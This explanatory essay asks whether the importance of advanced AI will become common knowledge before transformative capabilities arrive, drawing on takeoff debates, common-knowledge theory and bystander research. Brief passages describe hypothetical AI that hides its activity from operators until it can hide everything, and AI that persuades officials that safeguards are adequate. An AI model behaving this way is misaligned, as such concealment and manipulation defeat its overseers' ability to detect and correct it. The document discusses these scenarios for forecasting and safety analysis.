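# Will the importance of advanced AI be common knowledge before transformative capabilities arrive?

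## What common knowledge and takeoff mean

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who expect it disagree about whether everyone else will recognize its importance before it arrives. Some think that weaker systems will change the economy and politics first, so that governments, companies and voters all know how important AI is well before the most powerful systems exist. Others think the decisive advances will come abruptly, or inside a company where outsiders can't see them, or publicly but without any event that makes it acceptable to act.

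The answer affects what people preparing for advanced AI should work on now. If governments and large companies later take the problem seriously, they will bring far more money and staff than today's small field of safety researchers has, so the best early work is whatever they would neglect or could not finish in time. Otherwise, the people who already worry about AI will do most of the work, and they will have to tackle the central problems themselves.

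Karnofsky's 2016 *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* defined transformative AI by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, to explain what his employer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, meant to work on. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had made similar words sound ordinary. A minister who agrees that AI will be transformative may have in mind something about as large as the internet, and so not share the belief of someone using Karnofsky's definition.

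### Private belief, shared belief and common knowledge

A person's belief is private when they don't know who else holds it. A belief is widely shared when most members of a group hold it, whatever they think about one another's beliefs. Common knowledge is stronger than either because it requires that everyone in the group knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) credits the philosopher David Lewis with the first full analysis, in 1969. The game theorist Robert Aumann published his own mathematical definition in 1976.

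In *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (2001) shows why the extra layers matter with the example of two colleagues separated on a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to both of them to get off and come for a drink. Each would like to go, but only if the other goes too. If one hears the shout but cannot see whether the other heard it, the safe choice is to stay on. Suppose she then sees him look up. She now knows that he heard, but she cannot tell whether he knows that she heard. He may well stay on, so she stays on too. Both miss the drink, even though both heard the invitation and wanted to go together. A company that would slow its AI work only if its rivals did the same is in much the same position, as is a legislator who would back a strict law only alongside colleagues.

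A public statement can therefore change what people do even when everyone already knows the fact stated. The Stanford entry includes a puzzle about diners with barbecue sauce on their faces, none of whom can see their own. If two diners are messy, each sees the other's face and so already knows that somebody is messy. The cook then announces to the whole table that at least one face needs wiping, and says he will keep ringing a bell until it is done. Nobody wipes at the first ring. Each messy diner then reasons, "If my face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped his own at once, so mine must be messy too." Both wipe at the second ring. Each already knew what the cook announced, but until he spoke neither could be sure that the other knew it.

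Nobody can hold an infinite list in mind. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, tested whether people instead assume that everyone knows whatever happens in the open, among witnesses who can see one another. Participants read, for example, about two neighbours who see a car crash, and rated how sure they were that one knew that the other knew, up to six layers deep. When the neighbours had watched the crash together, confidence fell only from 76.2% at two layers to 72.5% at six. In the same study, 23.3% of answers wrongly credited deep mutual knowledge to a character who had only one-sided information. In a second study, which used videos, 89.5% of participants accepted a belief with eighteen layers when the event was public, against 17.5% when each witness had watched from hiding. Two neighbours are an easier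 case than a parliament or an industry, but the result suggests a workable standard for AI, which is whether something has happened so openly that each important actor can count on the others having seen it.

A belief can be widespread for years without becoming common knowledge. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately hold a belief but stay silent because they take other people's silence for disagreement. Similarly, people in a waiting room filling with smoke may stay seated because everyone else does.

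### What there is to know, and who may know it

"Recognising AI" can mean recognising at least four things: that AI is important, that it is dangerous, that its most powerful forms are near, and how to build them. People can learn any of these without the rest. An investor may be certain that AI is important and give no thought to danger. A scientist may think AI is dangerous but see no hurry because they expect its most powerful forms to be fifty years away. Knowledge of how to build those forms differs from the other three because its spread adds competitors and may shorten the time left for everybody.

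Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) lists widespread concern about AI risk as a separate condition from economic growth and from small failures that could serve as lessons. A reader's comment on the essay proposed a further condition, "foreseeability", which holds if nobody builds an AI with some transformative capability while most actors, weighted by their influence, think it very unlikely within a year. This condition concerns only how near actors think the capability is. The weighting is the useful part, because a million worried citizens may count for less than a few dozen officials who expect nothing soon.

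Common knowledge also depends on which group is meant. AI companies see their own results first, and staff who watch the same internal demonstration may have common knowledge of something that nobody else suspects. Researchers elsewhere rely on publications and released models. Investors watch revenue and spending, and can move capital in a day without first agreeing with one another. Governments can make rules that bind everyone, but they usually need some assurance of public support, and the public mostly learns about AI from products, news and the job market. Four propositions and five groups make twenty questions, and evidence on one seldom settles another. For example, a poll in which most voters call AI dangerous is weak evidence that finance ministries expect it to transform the economy within five years.

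### Two ways to define takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a modest influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* lists his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* explains that Bostrom measures from when a machine reaches human level to when it becomes radically superintelligent.

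*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) proposes a test for takeoff speed that doesn't require agreement on what "human level" means. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, arguing that somebody usually builds a slightly worse version of a thing before anybody builds the thing itself.

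Even a slow takeoff would mean much faster growth than today's. Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year (2^(1/4) − 1), while world output now grows at roughly 3%, which doubles it in about 23 years. Suppose growth in five successive years is 5%, 15%, 30%, 50% and 100%. Output multiplies by about 2.35 over the first four years (1.05 × 1.15 × 1.30 × 1.50), so it has doubled before the one-year doubling begins, and the takeoff is slow. If growth is instead 3%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100%, output multiplies by only 1.52 over the first four years, and the takeoff is fast. Even on the fast path, few economists would overlook the years of 10% and 30% growth, but by then very little time would be left.

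"Slow" here means slow compared with what some people fear. A slow takeoff by Christiano's test could take a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. Many arguments between people who expect "slow" and "fast" takeoff have come from this difference in vocabulary.

AI Impacts looked for precedents using a general version of the test, asking whether output has ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. It found one apparent case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. It did not count the industrial revolution as a case. Both cases are doubtful because estimates of output in prehistory are very rough, so they do little to rule out a third.

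The test is an imperfect guide to what people will notice, because AI can improve steadily for years while it is still too small a part of the economy to visibly affect total growth. If AI accounts for 0.1% of world output and triples in a year, it adds 0.2 percentage points to growth, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. At 10% of output, the same tripling adds 20 points. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a takeoff of this sort, in which the technology improves gradually but its economic effects appear suddenly. People who watched only national accounts would have almost no notice, even though engineers would have years of it.

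### The point of no return and usable warning time

Recognizing AI's importance helps only if it happens before the point of no return, after which preparation can no longer change the outcome much. Kokotajlo thinks of this point as the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, though he expects a drawn-out loss of influence more than a single day's event. He thinks it could well come years before economic growth picks up. He compares this to European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other societies could do little to reverse it. Yet world output was still on the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth sped up substantially only around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against leaning on the analogy, but it shows that an outcome can be largely settled long before it appears in economic output.

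Usable warning time is the time between recognition and the point of no return, minus the response lag, which is the time it takes to get from recognising a problem to having working measures in place. Suppose that legislators recognise a danger 36 months ahead. They need 24 months to pass a law, and the regulator and the companies need another 12 to apply it:

36 − 24 − 12 = 0

In this example, the response takes up all three years of notice. The figures are illustrative, but they show where time can be gained or lost. If each legislator is convinced at 36 months but waits another ten for a sign that colleagues agree, pluralistic ignorance lengthens the response lag and the result is −10. A company that can lock down its own model within two months of seeing the same danger has 34 months to spare.

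The same calculation applies to a slow takeoff. Suppose the four-year doubling begins 48 months before the first one-year doubling, governments mistake the first 12 months of unusual growth for a boom, and the point of no return comes 12 months before the one-year doubling starts. Governments then have 24 months to act, so a law that takes 36 months would come a year too late.

### Why takeoff speed does not settle who will know

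By Christiano's test, takeoff can be slow or fast whether or not the world recognises what is happening before the point of no return. People nonetheless often use "slow takeoff" as shorthand for "everyone will see it coming". In its textbook chapter *Takeoff*, the French AI safety centre CeSIA separates speed from continuity, meaning how smoothly and predictably capabilities improve, and treats continuity as the measure of surprise. This helps because even a very rapid advance can follow a trend that anyone could have extrapolated. But the trend becomes common knowledge only if somebody influential looks at it and believes it, and others know that they do.

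A slow, recognised takeoff is the most hopeful combination and the one that "slow takeoff" usually brings to mind. Weaker systems transform industries and show some of their faults while the consequences are still small. The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for this path mainly on the grounds that it gives society time to work out how to respond, and to coordinate once the danger is clearer.

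Takeoff can also be slow and still go unrecognised until it is too late. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government joins with a leading technology company, takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system is too expensive to change the economy but clever enough to neutralise its opponents, perhaps by helping to persuade officials that existing safeguards are adequate. World output doubles over four years, and then over one, only after the point of no return has passed. The takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's test, even though the economic warning came too late.

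In his companion scenario, takeoff is fast and AI's importance is widely recognised beforehand. New technology takes several years to spread through the world economy, so output hardly changes at first. Meanwhile, profitable applications of weaker AI and the clear trend of research have alarmed everyone. When growth finally responds, it jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30% in between. The jump would seem to come without warning to an economist who had only the output figures, even though people had been arguing about AI for years.

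The last combination, fast and unrecognised, resembles what *The first type of transformative AI?*, from the research organisation Forethought, calls a "silent" intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion is rapid progress that results when AI does the research that improves AI. On the silent path, this progress is too fast for other transformative technologies to develop and spread, so AI changes little in the world until extremely advanced systems already exist. Forethought argues that people who attend only to the most advanced AI are implicitly betting on something close to this path. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence would be fatal whether it arrived quickly or slowly, and that the possibility of a fast takeoff affects only how soon people must act.

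## The view that AI will change the world before it becomes most dangerous

The best-known case for expecting plenty of notice is *Takeoff speeds*, the 2018 essay in which Paul Christiano proposed the four-year doubling test. Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, thought that both sides expected superintelligent AI to be overwhelmingly powerful but disagreed about the years before anybody builds it. On the fast view, as he described it, weaker systems do some useful work but have little effect until the first truly general AI appears. Economic growth then jumps from 3% a year to 3,000%, without a period of 30% growth in between. Christiano expected AI that could produce growth of, say, 50% a year to arrive years, rather than months or decades, before AI that could double output in a single year.

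### Why a weaker version should come first

Powerful AI would be very valuable, so Christiano expected people to see it coming and invest heavily in it, rather than stumble on it while working on something else. A slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the technology itself, so with many well-funded teams at work, somebody will build the worse version first. If it is nearly as useful, its owners will use it. On this view, by the time the most powerful AI arrives, its predecessors will already have changed the economy and the military balance.

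Suppose a company could raise $10 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano reasons that it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone to spend $5 billion six months earlier on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and to collect six months of enormous profits. A rival who spent less, but sooner, would also already have a large military advantage.

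The claim that most needs defending is that a slightly worse AI would be nearly as useful. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gives one reason to believe this: people can supply whatever an AI lacks. An animal that can do only nine-tenths of what survival requires will die, but a system that does nine-tenths of an accountant's work is worth paying for if an accountant does the rest.

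### Four reasons to expect a jump

Christiano thought the best argument against his view was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. The two lineages separated only a few million years ago and their brains have much in common, yet only humans build spacecraft. If the slightly worse AI resembles a chimpanzee, it will be of little use, and the next version could transform the world without warning.

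He answered that natural selection had never favoured chimpanzees for their ability to do science or accumulate culture. Knowledge passed down the generations makes a group of humans very powerful, but the individual who passes it on gains almost nothing. A small change to the brain could therefore produce a huge gain in an ability that selection had not yet favoured. AI developers, by contrast, test their systems for usefulness and keep whatever improves it, so usefulness should rise more steadily. He thought an AI at the chimpanzee's stage of development would look nothing like a chimpanzee, and would almost certainly have been enough to dominate the world of 2018.

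Ngo doubts both parts of this answer. Culture may have been of little use to chimpanzees until their other abilities improved. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill lasts for about ten copyings on average, or about twenty at 95%. A modest improvement in memory or attention could then double how long knowledge survives, even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. AI researchers can also overlook simple ideas, as they did when they dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Ngo gave only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. He still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because so many other considerations bear on the question.

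*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives a different reason to distrust the comparison. When humans began to accumulate culture, they could suddenly use a vast amount of learning that would previously have been lost with each generation. AI has no comparable store of unused learning, because each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about a ninth as much as the latest one, so even a perfect method of reusing what they learned would add little.

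Another possible source of a jump is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and the improved AI makes further improvements faster. Christiano expected AI that is mediocre at this work to come before AI that is great at it. He later sketched a possible path in which AI doubles the speed of the whole field's research, doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. This path is smooth but short. If the intervals kept halving, every later doubling would fall within a year of the first (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months).

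A single missing insight could also cause a jump if one team found it and the rest did not. Christiano thought that important technologies had seldom depended on one idea like this. New approaches usually start out worse than established ones, and in a large field people notice them and invest in them well before they overtake the old ones. He gave solar power, digital computers and early cars as examples.

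Finally, AI might be of limited use until it crosses some threshold, such as the ability to teach itself any subject or to do a job with no human help. Christiano replied that if general learning ability is that valuable, designers will accept slower and more expensive systems to get it early, so the first general systems will be weak. He expected full automation to be similarly undramatic, because the last person a company removes from a process will by then be adding little to its output.

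### What the record of economic growth shows

If output has always grown in the way Christiano describes, a fast takeoff would be unprecedented. AI Impacts tested whether it has, using estimates of world output from Wikipedia, most of which came from a dataset the economist J. Bradford DeLong compiled in 1998. It found only two apparent exceptions, both in prehistory.

The earlier, less certain exception depends on an extrapolation. Output doubled in the 6,000 years before 4000 BC, which counts as an exception only if no previous doubling took 24,000 years or less. The records are too sparse to check this directly, but they show that output once took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, a third of the $1.8 billion needed to double. At that rate, doubling would have taken 45,000 years, so AI Impacts judged it unlikely that output had doubled in 24,000 years or less. The 300 years after 1300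 were nearly another exception. Output doubled in that time and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before it, but it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200.

The data have other weaknesses. According to a note from May 2020, the spreadsheet behind the result is "temporarily wrong", and the early figures seem to combine population estimates with an assumption that output per person hardly changed. A doubling of output in 4000 BC may therefore be little more than a guess about population size. In 2021 Christiano said he had meant his threshold to be faster than anything in history. When another participant pointed to the AI Impacts result, he conceded the mistake, though he suspected that better data would make the early accelerations look less sharp.

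By his test, the agricultural revolution looks fast and the industrial revolution slow. That is still awkward for him, because these are the two benchmarks for transformative AI, and two cases with different answers are a poor basis for estimating odds.

Evidence from individual technologies favours Christiano more clearly. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds that large jumps in an existing trend are rare. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do as wide a range of intellectual work as people can.) But it deals separately with things that go from zero to one, such as the first scooter, because every measure that starts at zero must leave it at some point. This limit is important because the dispute is partly about whether general intelligence is one of these things.

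### Precursors that changed nothing

In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a leading advocate of the fast view, went through Christiano's essay section by section in an online chat, then argued with him. Yudkowsky agreed that powerful AI will have precursors but denied that a machine with 95% of the necessary technology must have even 10% of the effect.

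One of his examples was the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, a pile of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago. An hour earlier, the pile could almost sustain one, but it had produced no useful power. Whether a chain reaction sustains itself depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the last. Over 10,000 generations, a burst of neutrons shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size at a factor of 0.999 but grows about 22,000-fold at 1.001, although the two factors differ by only 0.2%. If self-improvement in AI works similarly, a mediocre version could precede a great one by a month, or even an hour.

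Yudkowsky made the same point about the Wright Flyer. The Wright brothers built prototypes before it, but none was an aeroplane that flew a fifth as fast. Similarly, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Yudkowsky also doubted that useful earlier AI systems would have time to change the economy. He argued that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, but then spend months or years getting permission to sell it. Similarly, a company might build an AI that could drive a car perfectly, but the same technology might end the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car. He therefore expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI killed everyone, without any period of 30% or 3,000% growth.

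Christiano answered that the Wright Flyer had not mattered much when it first flew. Aeroplanes had to become far better before they changed the world, and by then a large industry was building them. He thought few people had competed with the Wrights because an early aeroplane was worth so little. He gave a similar explanation for the sudden advance that Google's DeepMind made at the board game Go with its program AlphaGo. A large laboratory had taken on a problem that had previously attracted little investment. He thought nobody could expect to do the same in an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars on research.

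The strength of this argument depends on how broadly one defines the field. Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wrights' workshop accounted for a tiny part of all spending on transport, and that companies were investing billions in better software when a small team built AlphaGo. An industry can attract heavy investment and still neglect a promising approach. Christiano thought this unlikely for AI because the techniques that help with general problem-solving are largely those that companies already use in their products.

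Christiano also argued that if one system could go from modest to overwhelming power in a day by improving itself, an earlier system could have done it in a month and would have got there first. This argument works only if the earlier system would have got there at all. A nuclear pile with a multiplication factor of 0.999 does not sustain a reaction, however long its builders wait. Christiano didn't think AI had any such threshold. He accepted nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule, but said nobody had given an argument for a threshold in AI as good as those physicists could have given in advance for nuclear weapons.

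He did accept that events could unfold as Yudkowsky expected under some conditions. He would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if total AI research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, or if people suddenly began using AI for AI research after a long period in which they refused to or could not. A ban on such use, if it later collapsed, could therefore produce the abrupt takeoff its supporters wanted to avoid.

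### The odds they gave

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet, because much of what Yudkowsky predicted would happen only when nobody was alive to settle it. Christiano suggested betting that global economic growth would reach 10% in some year before the end of the world, and he considered such growth very likely. Yudkowsky thought growth that high would be hard to reach, and said that if AI clearly caused it, events would look much more like Christiano's forecast than his own.

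Neither side of the wider discussion was certain. Christiano gave about 30% to a fast takeoff by his own test, and 10–20% to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky described. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Kokotajlo put 70% on fast and 30% on slow in an intuitive sense of the words, and about 85% on fast by the test of output doublings.

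Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued that a slow takeoff requires many things to happen. Somebody must develop AI that can double world output but cannot produce superintelligence within four years. Companies in many industries must then want to use it and know how to, and regulators must let them. All of this must happen before anyone else builds something much stronger. Yudkowsky endorsed this reasoning, which puts the probability of a slow takeoff far below 30%. However, some of these conditions tend to occur together. A world that invests trillions in AI probably also has companies eager to use it, so multiplying the probabilities as though they were independent would make a slow takeoff look less likely than it is.

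The odds of a slow takeoff also depend on when human-level AI arrives. Kokotajlo recalled Christiano saying that if it came within ten years, takeoff would probably be fast. If the first one-year doubling of output began in January 2031, a slow takeoff would require output to double in the four years before that, growing by an average of about 19% a year from January 2027. Anyone who expects transformative AI by 2030 therefore has little reason to count on the warning that Christiano described.

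### From a changed world to an alarmed one

Christiano wrote that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world where "crazy stuff" was already happening, and added that everyone would probably be "freaking out" by then. His arguments about prototypes and profits support the first claim. If they are right, AI's importance would also be hard to miss, because people would see the new products, the investment and the lost jobs, and would know that others saw them too. But his arguments give little reason to think that people will recognise the danger. If AI doubles a company's profits, for example, its shareholders may well conclude that AI is very good.

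*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* accepts that a slow takeoff would make the world very strange before AI could threaten human survival. It considers such a takeoff more likely to end well overall, but not safer in every respect.

Yudkowsky thought Christiano was imagining that the public would react to AI the way people already worried about it would. He compared this with Covid-19, which everyone knew about and which came in fairly predictable waves. He complained that in September 2021 the US drug regulator was still working at its usual pace, and that rich countries had stopped rushing to build vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. Politicians were alarmed, but they were not discussing the measures he thought their alarm should have prompted.

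Weaker AI might also give misleading evidence about the danger. Yudkowsky expected that an early system would learn to avoid actions its operators would notice and dislike, and that the operators would take this as a sign of good behaviour. A later system that could hide 95% of its activity would have a reason to do nothing suspicious until it could hide everything. People could then use the slightly weaker version every day without learning what the next one would do.

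Christiano and Yudkowsky had different pictures of a world in which things had become "crazy". Christiano meant Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Yudkowsky pictured people nervously wondering in private whether he had been right, but each assuming they must be wrong because nobody could say so in public. This pluralistic ignorance could exist alongside the spending that Christiano expected.

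Near the end of the conversation, Yudkowsky said that being proved right six months before the end of the world would be of little use to him. Christiano replied that he cared a lot about those six months, and that everything would probably be clearer by then. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about whether other people would notice. Six months of clarity could be enough for a company that can lock down its own model in two months, but not for a legislature that needs two years to pass a law.

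## The view that no signal will come in time

Well before his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky doubted that other people would notice in time. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he argued against waiting for some event to show that AGI was near before starting work on making it safe. He thought many researchers were following this plan without stating it. He expected plenty of evidence but no such event. People would always be able to dispute the evidence, so anyone who acted on it would risk looking foolish.

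### Why Yudkowsky thinks waiting will fail

Yudkowsky's argument starts with fire alarms. Most alarms are false, so he considers a ringing bell weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. Yet people who would hesitate over the smoke walk out when they hear the bell. He argues that they do so because the bell makes it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. In his account, people who hesitate over smoke tell themselves they are unsure about the fire, but they are really worried about how others will judge them.

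He suggests a way to check whether this applies to AI. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years, and finds this too uncertain to act on. They should imagine that everyone else gives the same odds and agrees on what to do. If acting then seems much easier, their hesitation had little to do with uncertainty about when AGI will arrive.

The next premise is that even experts misjudge how near a technology is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one in Chicago. People further from the work knew even less, and most of the world learned about atomic weapons from news of Hiroshima.

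Two cases chosen because the experts were wrong cannot show how often experts are wrong. Yudkowsky accepts that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. He argues that the forecast feels the same to the person making it either way, because it means only that they can't yet see how to do the thing. Fission is also a partial counterexample. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt about a possible uranium bomb in August 1939, more than three years before Fermi's pile worked, so some people saw it coming, although physicists as a group did not agree.

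Forecasters can also be surprised without having made a mistake. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the last one. If AGI depends on insights that arrive this unpredictably, a sensible forecast of the time remaining will not get shorter as AGI approaches.

Yudkowsky adds that the date depends on what the leading team knows, while most researchers judge by what they know themselves and by how hard the work feels with today's tools. He asked people on Twitter how many years back they would have to go to find a time when everything the whole field could do with neural networks was something a single graduate student could now do in a week. The most common answer was five years.

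At one conference, Yudkowsky questioned a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom had been agreeing that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one named a robot emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another named scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a computer can tell what a pronoun refers to. No one else answered. Yudkowsky concluded that confident talk of distant AGI was not based on any worked-out model of progress.

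He found similar signs of guesswork in a survey of 352 researchers. One group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Another group, asked about every task instead of every occupation, gave a 50% chance within 44 years. However, the first group had already answered questions about particular jobs, including one they expected machines to take over especially late, which may have made their final answer later.

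The last premise concerns what would change researchers' minds. In articles by leading scientists, Yudkowsky found three reasons for thinking AGI was far off: the writers did not know how to build it, they found it exhausting to make current systems work, and those systems still lacked common sense. The first reason will hold until someone is ready to build AGI. The second may always hold, because companies pay experts to do things that are still difficult. He thought the third would hold until AI seemed intelligent in ordinary conversation, by which time it would already be AGI.

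Researchers would explain away lesser achievements, often with good reason. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess needs less general intelligence than they had thought. The first impressive things machines do are likely to be the ones whose difficulty people had overestimated most.

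If all this is right, anyone who waits for agreement will wait until AGI exists or very nearly exists. Yudkowsky adds that if agreement did come earlier, safety work would no longer be neglected, so people who had waited would have missed the time when they could help most.

### What the smoke experiment found

The premise about embarrassment rests mainly on an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room, either alone or with two other people. According to a textbook from the American college CNM, the experimenters waited a few minutes, released white smoke through a wall vent, and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room.

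Of the participants who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. If people in groups of three had behaved the same way, at least one person should have reported it in over 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone did in only three of the eight groups. A reader's comment on *Beyond fire alarms*, a reply to Yudkowsky by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, quotes the original paper as saying that only one of the 24 people in these groups reported the smoke in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant, and only three did so at all. In another version, the other two people were actors who ignored the smoke, and 10% of participants reported it, according to the forum post *Bystander Apathy*. Yudkowsky's essay gives the same figures.

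Eight groups are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. The reason the groups sat still is less clear. Yudkowsky attributes it to pluralistic ignorance, which would mean that they were privately worried. But participants who had not reported the smoke told the experimenters that they had not thought it was a fire. Their explanations, which Grace (2021) quotes from the paper, included steam, vapour from the air conditioning and, in two cases, a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire accurately. Almost all of them said they had paid little or no attention to the other people.

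They may have been hiding their fear from the experimenters, or from themselves. But if they were telling the truth, the group had changed what they believed, and telling them it was safe to speak up would have made little difference. It would also make little difference to an AI researcher who has sincerely concluded from colleagues' calm that there is nothing to worry about.

An earlier experiment by the same psychologists also suggests that embarrassment is only part of the explanation. Participants heard someone in another room having what sounded like a severe seizure. Those who thought four other people could hear it were less likely to help than those who thought they were the only one, even though the supposed bystanders could not see what they did. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* lists three causes that Latané and Darley identified: worry about an audience,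 the influence of other people's behaviour, and diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone feels less obliged to act because others could. Common knowledge would help with the first but might worsen the third. Once every government knows that the others are aware of a danger, each may leave it to the others.

The general finding has more evidence than this particular experiment. Barleben and O'Mahony's textbook chapter, *Bystander Effect*, relies mainly on a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida, which covered many kinds of emergency. People who were alone helped more often than people in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons, with rates of about 75% for those alone and under 53% for those in groups. Another reader of *Beyond fire alarms* asked the research tool Elicit how often people ignore fire alarms when they are with others. The answer included no replications of the smoke experiment, and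 the reader gathered from Grace's essay that no peer-reviewed ones existed. The psychologist Dominic Abrams repeated the experiment for a film, but told Grace that his team never wrote up the results.

Other people's presence sometimes encourages action instead of discouraging it. Barleben and O'Mahony describe a study in which Mark Levine and Simon Crowther showed participants security footage of a man attacking a woman. Women said they were more likely to step in when with other women, and less likely when with men. Rutkowski, Gruder and Romer expected close-knit groups to reverse the usual effect, because larger groups put more pressure on members to follow shared norms. A group of AI researchers who see raising concerns as part of the job might therefore speak up sooner than any of them would alone.

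### Whether people need an alarm

Grace agrees that people take fewer precautions when others are watching, but she doubts that they are waiting for an alarm or need one. People often don't leave when a real fire alarm rings. In Abrams's film, a participant sitting with calm actors stays put while an alarm rings and the room fills with smoke. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left quickly when a fire warden told them to. If everyone knows that people often ignore alarms, nobody who hears one can be sure that the others will think it sensible to leave.

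She thinks alarms work in more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep. In a school or dormitory, they mean that somebody in authority will be annoyed with anyone who stays. They also give cautious people a reason for leaving other than their own nerves. None of these effects requires common knowledge, and most can happen gradually.

She also questions whether fear of seeming afraid is the real obstacle. She expects that leaving a room full of people because banknotes were falling past the window, or wearing a cape in public, would feel just as awkward, though neither suggests fear. She uses the broader term "groupstruck" for people held back by an audience. One possible cause is that walking out looks like an attempt to lead, which is humiliating if nobody follows.

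These explanations make different predictions. Suppose somebody stands up and says, "I'm just going outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person." Saying this should make leaving harder if people mainly fear looking frightened, and easier if they mainly fear seeming to give orders. Grace's intuition is that leaving would be easier, but she reports no experiment that tests this.

Grace disagrees with Yudkowsky mainly about partial signals. In her experience, people who smell smoke at home ask each other about it and go to look, and their concern grows or fades as they compare impressions. She thinks societies often respond to danger in much the same way. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for their hypothesis in 1976, and bans on the chemicals responsible followed. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines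 genes from different organisms, also began with a few biologists, and colleagues opposed them until the end.

On this view, AI had several partial alarms by 2021. Somebody who felt foolish saying that AI seemed frightening could ask whether a friend had seen what the language model GPT-3 could do. They could also cite a survey that Grace had helped to run, in which the median machine-learning researcher gave about a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. People can also create alarms deliberately. Grace proposes choosing measurable thresholds in advance and getting respected institutions to agree on what everyone should do once AI crosses them. Officials could then follow the agreed rule without having to look frightened.

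One commenter on *Beyond fire alarms* objected that alarms may well be rare, but that their absence is the problem. He pointed to Covid-19, the Chernobyl disaster and global warming as dangers that people failed to coordinate against in advance. Grace's examples show that concern can spread without an alarm, but not that it spreads fast enough. She partly concedes this in a footnote, writing that she expects coordinated action on AI to come later than she would like and suspects it will come too late. So she and Yudkowsky disagree less about the outcome than about what people should do. Yudkowsky tells people to act now because they will always feel this unsure, while Grace tells them to correct for the pressure to seem calm and then follow the evidence as it changes.

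### How a silence can end

Yudkowsky's argument depends on people staying silent until AGI arrives. Their silence today is weak evidence that they will, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. His main example is a riot, but the model also fits people deciding whether to say publicly that AGI may be near.

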